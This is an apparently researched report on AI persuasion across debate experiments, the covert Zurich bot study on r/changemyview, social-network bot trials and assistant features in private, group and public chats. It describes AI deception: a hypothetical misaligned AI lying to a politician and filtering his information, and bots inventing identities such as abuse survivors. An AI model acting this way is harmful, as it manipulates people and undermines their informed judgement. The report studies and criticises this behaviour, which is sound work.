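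They also tested whether discussing a debate helps people after they read it. Participants in small groups read a debate, which raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy after the discussion was 62.2%. The participants had all read the same debate and had no specialist knowledge of the subject, so they may have had little new information to share.

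Counting votes without discussion did slightly better. Individuals who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for majority votes and 65.3% for votes weighted by each person's confidence. If three people who were each right 61.3% of the time made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 67% of the time. The smaller gain from ordinary voting could be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if debates that misled one person tended to mislead others.

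### Whether someone affected will expose a lie

Some people expect serious lies by AI systems to be exposed, because the people harmed will find out and object. An illustrative calculation gives this view some support. Someone who knows first-hand that a claim is false might spot it 80% of the time and speak up in 90% of those cases, which makes the chance of an objection 72%. That compares with a 46% chance that at least one of twenty ordinary listeners objects, if each speaks up 30% of the time after spotting a false claim.

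A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues against this view. In its hypothetical example, an AI system that has given a politician excellent advice for years falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is undermining the politician. A think-tank report and emails from constituents seem to confirm the claim, but AI systems have written or influenced these too. The politician appears to have several sources, but most trace back to the same AI.

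The adviser is the person most likely to expose the lie, but is absent from the private conversations where the AI makes its case. The AI may also filter or summarise the politician's information so that it leaves out the adviser's side. If the AI chooses which evidence to show, it may need few outright lies. Even after hearing the adviser, the politician may treat the denial as one argument against many. The post cites tobacco executives, who long maintained that smoking was safe despite attempts to correct them.

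According to the post, a rival AI system is the best hope of exposing the lie, because the politician might trust it just as much. But the rival would need a reason to do so and access to the relevant conversation, and AI systems with different goals might still collude. If two systems did contradict each other, the politician might believe the wrong one or dismiss the disagreement as a routine error. People who respond by trusting AI less might also lose out to competitors who keep relying on it. The post recommends placing AI systems with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and limiting the memory that copies of one system share across a government.

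This argument rests on an imagined case and assumes that the AI is highly capable, deceptive and subject to few safeguards. Its strongest point is about what people get to see. An adviser in the same group chat as the politician could answer the accusation immediately, and the politician could then ask for evidence in front of both. The debate experiments also suggest that hearing an opposing AI can protect people from a misleading one. But the researchers made sure that everyone heard both sides, whereas someone who relies on a single assistant has to look for the other side themselves.

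## AI replies in public threads and social networks

On a public forum, anyone who opens a thread can read a reply addressed to one person and object to it. The best-known field test of AI persuasion took place on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum with nearly 4 million members where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The researchers ran the test without permission from the forum or Reddit. They measured only the effect on the person who had started each thread.

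### Covert replies on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used covert AI agents to write replies on the forum. The researchers withheld their names, including from their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They told the forum's moderators only after they had finished posting, and they discontinued the study after a public outcry in April 2025. The results never went through peer review, and the figures are provisional because the draft describes the experiment as still running.

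A program filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions:

- generic, in which the models saw only the post
- personalised, in which they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the person's last 100 posts and comments
- community-tuned, in which the replies came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum before

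The generic and personalised replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and an account posted it, typically after a delay of about 15 minutes.

*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 of them had been "shadow-banned", so they could still post but nobody else could see what they wrote. The other 13 averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, apparently in total, on a forum that receives about 7,000. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments, while the draft covers replies to 1,061 posts.

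When a comment changes a poster's view, even in part, the poster can award it a "delta". The researchers used the share of comments that earned one as their measure of success:

| Comments by | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community-tuned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

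The comparisons between the AI conditions are the most trustworthy because the researchers randomised them. Personalised replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones. If the conditions were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 8 points, so the experiment can't resolve the disagreement among laboratory studies about personalisation. The community-tuned replies did about half as well as the others, but they came from a different model, so imitating the forum's style may not have been the reason.

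### Why the human baseline is weak

The draft reports that the AI replies were three to six times as successful as human comments. But people choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. The human baseline covers top-level comments in general, presumably including hurried one-line replies, while each AI reply had been selected over 15 others.

The researchers partly dealt with this problem by comparing the AI replies with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of these users, and a higher rate than 98% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The results also held when the researchers accounted for how quickly each comment appeared.

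Deleted posts are a more serious problem. The researchers excluded every post that was later deleted, which removed 583 of the 1,061. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would overstate the AI's success. In the worst case, none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, and the average AI success rate would fall from about 15% to 7%. That is still more than twice the human rate, and the comparison may understate the AI's advantage because the human baseline may also have excluded deleted posts.

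A delta is also a poor measure of persuasive effect. Nobody recorded posters' opinions on a scale before and after reading the replies, and there was no control group of posts without an AI reply. A poster who reads twenty comments may credit one for a change of mind that several helped cause. Some posters may award deltas out of politeness, and people who post on this forum have already said they are open to changing their minds.

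The study had no controls for other bots, so some of the AI replies may have been persuading bots rather than people, as Alpert and Adams (2025) point out in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’*. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that the comparison with human commenters also assumes they were not using AI to improve their arguments.

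### Invented lives

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI-written comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them for the ways in which they tried to seem credible:

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with the poster or corrects them | 93.3% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a study or a law | 74.8% |
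| Concedes or agrees with something | 72.6% |
| Claims personal experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to the reader's identity or a social group | 46.1% |
| Uses vivid cases to suggest that something is common | 43.8% |
| Claims a social, professional or personal identity | 42.9% |
| Claims formal credentials | 3.9% |

The AI system invented the personal experiences it described. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

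Jaidka and Ahmed compare these figures with earlier studies of human comments on the same forum. Most of those comments made no claim to authority, and disagreement was about as common in them as concession. The forum requires every top-level comment to challenge some part of the post, which would explain much of the AI's disagreement. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that a comparison with human comments in the same threads would be more reliable.

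The percentages are rough because another language model assigned the labels. Two people checked 400 of its labels for biased reasoning and agreed with about 95% of them, but the researchers had already used the same sample to improve the model's instructions. Some categories also seem too broad. References to identity were supposed to be about the person being addressed, but the published examples include "teenagers" and "American tourists".

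The analysis did not measure persuasion, so it doesn't show which tactics worked. The released comments aren't labelled by condition, so they don't show whether the invented identities were more common in personalised replies.

According to the draft, forum users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments. The comments were spread across 1,515 threads, which would have made them hard to spot, since a reader almost never saw two together. Each seemed to come from a plausible stranger with a relevant story. To become suspicious, a reader would have had to look through the account's other comments and notice, for example, that its life story was inconsistent or too convenient.

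Personal stories are also hard to check. A reader can look up a statistic but has no practical way to find out whether an anonymous stranger works at a shelter. Questioning someone who says they survived abuse may seem cruel, so sceptical readers may stay quiet.

Onlookers may instead have helped the AI by upvoting its comments. The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, or about six per comment, in a score based on other users' votes. This shows that people liked the comments, but not whether the comments changed their opinions or whether visible approval made the original posters more likely to award a delta, as research on applause might suggest.

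### The moderators' objections and the researchers' defence

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025. After discussion, the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April and said they would have refused permission if the team had asked. The experiment had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content, and the moderators also objected to the profiling of members and the false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators compared the experiment with OpenAI's work, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on its members.

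The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that real manipulators would not ask for consent. They also noted that members of this forum invite counterarguments and that a person had reviewed every comment.

The need to keep posters unaware is a reason not to warn them individually, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't ask the moderators. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that a study can sometimes go ahead without individual consent if no other method would answer the question. She says researchers still need consent from whoever is responsible for the community, and must tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. In her view,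 posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk.

The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* found that the instructions for the profiling model falsely claimed that users had given informed consent. The university formally warned the lead researcher, though it described the risks as minimal and the findings as important. The moderators had asked the university to block publication because they feared it would encourage more such experiments. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

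### A truthful bot in small social networks

Participants can consent to an experiment without knowing which messages come from AI. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), Proma, Pate and colleagues told 1,265 Americans that they might interact with a bot. The experiment measured how far the bot persuaded people to believe true statements and reject false ones. It ran from October to December 2024, around the presidential election.

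People took part in batches of 10 to 28. Each batch discussed one topic, such as immigration or inflation, over three rounds. Every round had a new statement about the topic and three stages:

1. Participants rated how strongly they believed the statement on a five-point scale and explained why.
2. They read three other answers and rated the statement again. In the control group, all three answers came from other participants. In the treatment group, two came from participants and one came from a bot.
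3. They saw six answers and chose three authors to follow, who then became more likely to appear in later rounds.

The bot, which ran on GPT-4o mini, was told whether each statement was true. It drew on more than 70,000 news articles and wrote up to four sentences in favour of the correct answer. It used the news sources and style of argument that a program had predicted would suit each participant.

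The researchers measured accuracy by scoring each rating from 0 to 4, based on its distance from the correct end of the scale. Someone who strongly believes a false statement has an error of 4, which falls to 2 if they become unsure.

Average error fell by 0.35 points in the treatment group and 0.10 in the control group, a difference of 0.25, or about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One table in the paper swaps the groups' labels, but the text and graphs agree on which is which. The main tests treat participants as independent even though they read one another's answers, but the difference would probably remain statistically significant after a correction for this. The experiment did not test whether the difference lasted.

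Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that personalisation caused the benefit, because no group had a bot that gave everyone the same accurate argument. The bot's answer also replaced one from a participant who might have been wrong, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing a correct answer with sources.

### Whom participants chose to follow

In the treatment group, 70.2% of participants followed the bot at least once, which isn't evidence of a strong preference for it. The bot was always one of the six authors on offer and participants chose three, so someone choosing at random would follow it half the time in each round. If those choices were independent, 87.5% of people would follow it at least once in three rounds.

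In the treatment group, 38% of participants followed the bot in all three rounds and about 30% never followed it. If they had chosen at random, each figure would have been 12.5%. Participants seem to have divided into those who wanted to hear from the bot and those who didn't. Some of the consistency may be inertia, because participants kept following the same accounts unless they removed them.

The bot had no clear advantage over an accurate human. People in the treatment group followed the bot about as often as people in the control group followed the most accurate participant available to them (*P* = 0.12 for the difference).

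Participants with a bot also appeared to choose more accurate human peers. Proma and colleagues averaged the errors of the people each participant followed, excluding the most accurate person. They found an average error of 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group, and concluded that the bot led people to seek out others whose views were closer to the truth.

However, this way of calculating the average could produce a gap by itself. Suppose three human peers have errors of 1, 2 and 3. If a participant in the control group follows all three, the calculation drops the most accurate one, which leaves an average error of 2.5. If a participant in the treatment group follows the bot and two of the same peers, chosen at random, the calculation drops the bot, whose error is 0, and the two remaining peers have an expected average error of 2.

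Neither participant in this example preferred accurate people, yet the gap is 0.5 points, close to the 0.46 found in the experiment. Participants did not follow the bot in every round, so the calculation may not explain the whole difference. But it weakens the evidence that the bot changed people's choice of human peers. A fairer comparison would drop only the bot and average the errors of all the human peers in both groups.

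### Influence through other people

An AI system can influence someone who never reads its messages. A reader may repeat its argument to a friend, or vote for its comment so that more people see it. Proma and colleagues suggest that an AI system could also change whom people listen to. The direct effect is the change caused by reading the AI's message, and the indirect effect is the change that comes through other people.

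Indirect effects can add up. Suppose a message persuades 100 readers, and each newly persuaded person goes on to persuade an average of *r* others. The total is

100 + 100*r* + 100*r*<sup>2</sup> + … = 100 / (1 − *r*),

as long as *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.2, the message persuades 125 people in total, and with *r* at 0.5 it persuades 200. Onlookers who publicly correct the message could reduce *r*, and they could also win back some of the original readers.

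The social-network experiment can't separate the two effects. Everyone in the treatment group had their own bot, so nobody was exposed to it only through other people. The answers participants read from one another also seem to have been first answers, written before they saw the bot's response to that statement. The bot's argument therefore probably didn't spread between participants within a round, although it might have affected their own answers in later rounds.

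Participants' error fell by 0.47 points in rounds when they followed the bot and by 0.21 when they didn't. Proma and colleagues suggest that people may have changed their minds because of the bot and then followed it. But people who care more about accuracy might be more likely both to change their minds and to follow the bot. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell which author influenced whom.

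To measure indirect influence, researchers could give a bot to half the members of some groups, leave other groups without one, and let everyone read the revised answers of others in their group. The bot could influence members who never saw it only through their peers. If those members' error fell by 0.15 points, compared with 0.10 in groups without a bot, the indirect effect would be 0.05 points.

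### Disclosure, accuracy and onlookers

The two experiments differ in almost every way that might affect how an audience responds:

| | r/changemyview | Social-network experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew | Nothing about the AI | That a bot might be present |
| What the AI argued | Against the poster's view | For the correct answer |
| Who could see its message | Anyone who opened the thread | Apparently only the person it was written for |
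| Measure | Deltas from the original poster | Change in belief accuracy |

The social-network experiment was only partly disclosed, since the bot appeared in the list as another player. Afterwards, 51% of the treatment group said they had felt they were interacting with bots, but so did 22% of the control group, who had met none. The results therefore don't show how people respond to a message clearly labelled as AI.

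*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) provides an anecdotal comparison from YouTube, where a system fact-checked videos and posted comments under a profile that identified it as an AI agent. YouTube removed many of its early comments, possibly because they contained links or a disclosure that a bot wrote them. Later comments received some likes and supportive replies, but one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. That user did not address the argument but did tell other readers that an AI had written the comment, which nobody did on r/changemyview.

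Neither main experiment shows whether onlookers would correct a misleading AI. On Reddit, people could object to the AI's comments, but the researchers did not report how often they did or whether it mattered. In the social-network experiment, the bot sent each participant a static message that appeared among public ones. Participants could like or dislike it, but their peers apparently never saw it and so could not correct or endorse it.

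Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious bot with a similar design could spread misinformation. Such a bot might be less persuasive than theirs, because participants in both groups tended to follow people whose answers were more accurate. But it could be just as persuasive if participants were responding to cited sources and a confident tone. Researchers could test this by having the bot defend a false statement where the whole group can see it, then correcting everyone at the end.

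## Assistants in private chats, group chats and public feeds

The same AI assistant may answer one person in private, a group of friends in a shared chat, or everyone who reads a public thread. The company that runs the assistant decides which settings to offer, and so determines who can object to a misleading answer.

### Private assistants with memory

When someone uses ChatGPT alone, nobody else sees the answers, but the model may have a lot of information about that person. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved details, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It may list these sources below an answer that used them, but the list may omit some of the factors that shaped the answer.

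Meta personalises conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, using people's age, gender and location, and the posts and advertisements they interact with. PhoneArena reports that Meta AI remembers details from one-to-one chats but not from group chats. On WhatsApp, people can hold separate conversations with the assistant, but Help Net Security's *Meta AI in WhatsApp organizes chats and reopens privacy issues* notes that the assistant's memory covers all of them unless the user turns memory off.

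Most of the experiments on tailoring gave models far less information than this, so their small gains may not carry over.

If a private assistant misleads its user, only the user is there to object. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that watchdogs can't track these messages, whereas the media and public outcry often expose misleading political campaigns. The company running the assistant can usually check its own records, but Meta can't do this for Incognito Chat, which it announced in May 2026. A secure system processes the messages without letting Meta read them. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* adds that the company doesn't save the conversations and that messages disappear by default.

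This is useful to someone with an embarrassing medical question. But if the assistant gives bad advice, there is no record of it unless the user made a copy, so outsiders have to rely on technical checks of the system. Two security firms have audited it, but TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports scrutiny of the mechanism meant to help outsiders verify it.

### Assistants in group chats

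ChatGPT's group chats were much closer to the shared discussions that researchers have studied. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a pilot in which a user could invite up to 20 people into one conversation with the model. Everyone could see the same answers and who else was there, so any member could object. ChatGPT replied or stayed quiet depending on the flow of the discussion. It did not use anyone's personal memory or create new memories from the chat.

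OpenAI suggested that friends could use ChatGPT as an "impartial referee" in a debate. A referee may have more influence than a facilitator, because the group has asked it to say who is right. Groups could give the model custom instructions, which might bias its judgement.

OpenAI is withdrawing group chats from ChatGPT. People have been unable to create or join them since 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Existing chats are read-only in the UK, while people elsewhere can still send messages for now. Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot, had a similar feature for up to 32 people, as The Decoder's *Microsoft Copilot introduces a group chat feature* reported at its launch. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* gives 18 August 2026 as the start of its gradual removal. Both companies said they wanted a simpler product,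 and neither cited concerns about influence.

*Introducing Teams Mode for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Herskowitz, 2025) describes how employees can bring Copilot into a Microsoft Teams group chat, where colleagues see one another's questions and the answers. Someone who has consulted Copilot alone can choose which messages to copy into the group. This saves time and protects privacy, but it also lets people share only the answers that support their case. Pairs in the breakout-room experiment did much the same when they reported back selectively from private conversations with an AI agent.

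People can also bring Meta AI into a WhatsApp group chat by mentioning it, and everyone in the group sees the question and the answer. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) explains that the assistant could read only messages that mentioned it or replied to it, and that it could not message a group first. With so little context, an assistant would struggle to follow a discussion, let alone influence it.

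In mid-2026, WhatsApp began testing a private alternative to the shared assistant with a small number of users. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* describes a panel where one member can ask about the group's conversation without the others seeing. Unlike the shared version, the private one can use the conversation as context, so it can summarise recent messages, explain them and help write a reply.

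Side Chat could let an assistant influence a group that doesn't know the assistant is involved. If the assistant drafts one member's argument about where the family should go on holiday, the others can still object to the argument, but they will think it is their relative's own view. If three members consult the same assistant separately and it recommends the same place each time, the family may think the three reached the same view independently. This is a possible effect of the design, but researchers have not observed it.

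| Setting | Who sees the answer | Use of personal memory | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, private chat | The user | Yes, if switched on | The user |
| ChatGPT, group chat (being retired) | Every member | No | Any member |
| Copilot in a Teams group chat | Every member | Possible, with the asker's approval | Any member |
| Meta AI, mentioned in a WhatsApp group | Every member | Does not remember details from group chats | Any member |
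| WhatsApp Side Chat (limited test) | The person who asked | Uses the group's messages but stores nothing afterwards | The person who asked |

Group chats with an assistant as a visible member are becoming less common, at least in consumer products, while companies add more private ways to use AI. The many experiments on one-to-one persuasion are therefore more relevant to current products than one might have expected a year ago.

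### Public replies

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when a user mentions it under a post. People often ask it whether the post is true. Anyone reading the thread can see the answer, including the post's author, who has the most reason to dispute it.

An assistant can tailor a public reply to the recipient without access to private memory, as happened with some of the covert replies on r/changemyview. But other people also read the reply, and they may become suspicious if it is oddly personal.

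Public feeds also let strangers compare the assistant's replies to different people. In May 2025, Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed the pattern and shared examples, and xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. If these replies had appeared only in private chats, each user might have assumed theirs was a misreading of the question.

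The problem was easy to spot because the replies were off topic. A slight slant in answers to political questions would be much harder to notice, since each answer would seem relevant. Public replies also spread mistakes. If 10,000 people read a false answer and a later correction reaches 40% of them, the other 6,000 see only the mistake.

When Grok contradicts a post, the person who wrote it may be the hardest to persuade. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment suggested that people hold more firmly to a view they have already put in writing for others to see. Readers who have not taken a position have less to lose by changing their minds, so a study that measured only the writer's response could underestimate a public reply's total influence.

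### Persuasive habits in ordinary answers

Most people consult an assistant for help, and nobody has told the assistant to change their minds. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined whether models use persuasive techniques anyway. The researchers took 40 questions from Reddit forums on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of complex subjects. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. The assistant had instructions to be persuasive in half the conversations and only minimal instructions in the rest.

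Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the techniques in each reply from a list of 40. With minimal instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies contained at least one, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The table gives approximate figures for three techniques, some of them worked out from the differences that the researchers report:

| Technique | AI, minimal instructions | AI, told to persuade | Human comments |
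|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 69% | 77% | 23% |
| Framing, or stressing one side of an issue | 34% | 53% | 5% |
| Encouraging the user to reflect | 21% | 4% | 3% |

A logical appeal is often just an explanation, so the near-universal use of these techniques is less alarming than it sounds. The models made logical appeals in 82% of their replies to questions from the forum for simple explanations, where people are asking for reasons. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that using a technique doesn't make a message persuasive. The users were also simulated, so the study couldn't measure whether the messages changed anyone's opinion.

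Length could also explain much of the gap between AI and human replies. Suppose each sentence has a 30% chance of containing a persuasive technique. A three-sentence comment would then have a 66% chance of containing at least one, and a twenty-sentence reply would have a 99.9% chance, even though the rate per sentence is the same.

Models almost stopped encouraging users to reflect when they were told to persuade. Ordinary advice therefore differs from the deliberate persuasion in most experiments, and those experiments may overstate how strongly an assistant influences people in everyday use.

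The models' choice of techniques depended much more on the topic than on the user's style. In conversations about mental health, for example, 53% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 20% across all topics. Such a habit could affect a large audience because the model would repeat it with many users who never compare answers. But the audit did not record which conclusions the models favoured. However many techniques an assistant uses, average opinion will not change if it nudges half its users towards a policy and half away from it.

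### Whether laboratory effects become real influence

Researchers pay people in experiments to read what a chatbot writes, but elsewhere a persuader must first get their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting attention is the hard part, and that AI's real influence will be much smaller than laboratory results suggest. He also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception.

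Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. These figures include the cost of reaching people. For example, if it costs $2 to get someone to talk to a campaign's chatbot and the conversation persuades one person in 30, the cost per persuaded voter is $60. Either making the chatbot twice as persuasive or halving the cost of getting people to talk to it would halve this figure.

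Voters also hear from other people and other campaigns. If rival campaigns have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, their effects may largely cancel out. Follow-up surveys in the one-to-one experiments also found that the effects fade. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the large *Science* study with university researchers, says in *How do AI models persuade?* that it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations outside a study. It also reports little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale.

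Simon's argument works well against a campaign that has to attract people to its own chatbot. It is weaker against the company behind a popular assistant, or anyone who can secretly change the assistant's instructions, because users already give the assistant their attention when they bring it questions, often about what to do. Even a tiny effect on each user could add up. An assistant that moved 10 million users by 0.1 points each would produce a total shift of 1 million points, twice as much as a campaign that moved 50,000 people by 10 points each.

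That calculation assumes that the tiny effects all go in the same direction, last equally long and aren't cancelled by other sources. People who ask an assistant about an election will probably also see news and talk to friends. Someone who asks about an obscure local ballot measure may hear about it from nobody else, so the assistant's slant is less likely to be offset. The crucial unknown is the size of the effect in ordinary use, which a survey of opinions after one paid conversation can't measure.

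### What developers and regulators test

AISI's study, like most others, tested how persuasive a model can be in many separate conversations, each with one person. It doesn't show whether users would notice contradictions if they compared their conversations, or how a group would respond to a shared answer.

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether models are safe to release. It removed the category in April 2025, saying it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. It is concerned about models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. That could include many parallel conversations, but the framework does not prescribe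 a test in which several people share a chat.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It explicitly protects groups as well as individuals.

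An assistant that gives one-sided but accurate arguments would probably not meet this definition. A tiny effect on millions of people is also hard to fit into it, because no individual may suffer significant harm even if the combined effect changes an election. Regulators would have to show significant harm to the group, which would require evidence from many users.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to addressing scale. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, and mentions the targeting of large populations. But developers could still measure the effect in one-to-one experiments and multiply it by an assumed number of users. That would miss how discussion among users could expose a false claim or spread it.

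### Measures that might help

Making conversations easy to share is one way to let outsiders check private answers. In the voting model, private messages lose their advantage when everyone compares them. Sharing a transcript could have the same effect, since a friend who knows the subject might spot a false claim that the user missed.

OpenAI leaves memory sources out of shared links, so a friend who reads a ChatGPT conversation can't see which past chats or emails shaped the answer, and might mistake a tailored argument for ChatGPT's standard answer. Including the sources could reveal private information, such as a medical problem mentioned in an old conversation. A reasonable compromise would be to mark which answers used memory without showing the details, and to let users remove personal passages before sharing. Even then, volunteers would choose which conversations to share, so their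 transcripts would not be a representative sample.

Tests with simulated users avoid most of these privacy problems. Researchers could create hundreds of accounts with different ages, interests and political views, ask them all the same questions and look for contradictory factual claims in the answers. Answers should sometimes differ, since good exercise advice depends on a person's health, but an answer about whether a tax raised revenue last year should not depend on the user's political views.

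The number of accounts limits what such a test can find. If one user in 100 would receive a misleading claim, 300 simulated users would have a 95% chance of encountering it. If only one in 10,000 would receive it, researchers would need about 30,000 simulated users for the same chance. Models also vary their wording at random, so researchers would have to repeat each question several times from each account to show that a difference was due to the user's profile. The test would miss a false claim that every user receives, and simulated accounts may not reproduce the memory that builds up over months of real use. But Poungpeth and colleagues show that running thousands of simulated conversations is practical, and a regulator could run such tests without reading anyone's messages.

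There is less evidence for disclosure. Warnings did not remove the advantage of microtargeted advertisements, and people in Tomaino's experiments argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI system. A label is still worth having in a group, where readers may otherwise count an AI agent as an independent person. Labelling text that someone wrote with help from Side Chat would be more intrusive, since it would reveal that they had privately asked for help.

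Links to outside sources let users check a claim without relying on the assistant's defence of it, but only if the links are correct. *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes tests by public broadcasters in which 45% of AI answers about the news had significant problems, usually missing or misleading attribution. About 20% contained outdated information or a significant invented detail. Zuckerman also notes that more than two thirds of Google searches end without a click, so many people would not follow a correct link either.

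News organisations also lose advertising income when fewer people visit their sites, and some have responded with paywalls, which make it harder to check claims against their reporting. The privacy risk is small by comparison, though a website may learn its visitors' interests. WhatsApp's Side Chat reduces a related risk by searching the web without linking the query to the user's account.

Companies can also limit what an assistant remembers in a shared chat. OpenAI kept personal memory out of group chats altogether. One user complained in *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that this made ChatGPT's tone inconsistent and forced people to repeat themselves. In Microsoft Teams, if an answer may draw on someone's memory, that person is supposed to preview and approve it before the group sees it. But a reader commented under Herskowitz's announcement that Copilot had posted information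 from their memory without asking.

These limits probably protect privacy more than they reduce persuasion, since personal data added little to persuasiveness in most experiments. If an assistant reveals someone's illness in a work chat, fixing the software later won't undo the disclosure. Group members can face a second privacy risk when the assistant answers in front of the group. *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does*, a 2025 article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explains that questions to Meta AI in a WhatsApp chat lack the end-to-end encryption that protects the other messages, and that Meta can use them to train AI. Using Meta AI in a family chat therefore gives Meta access to the questions and answers.
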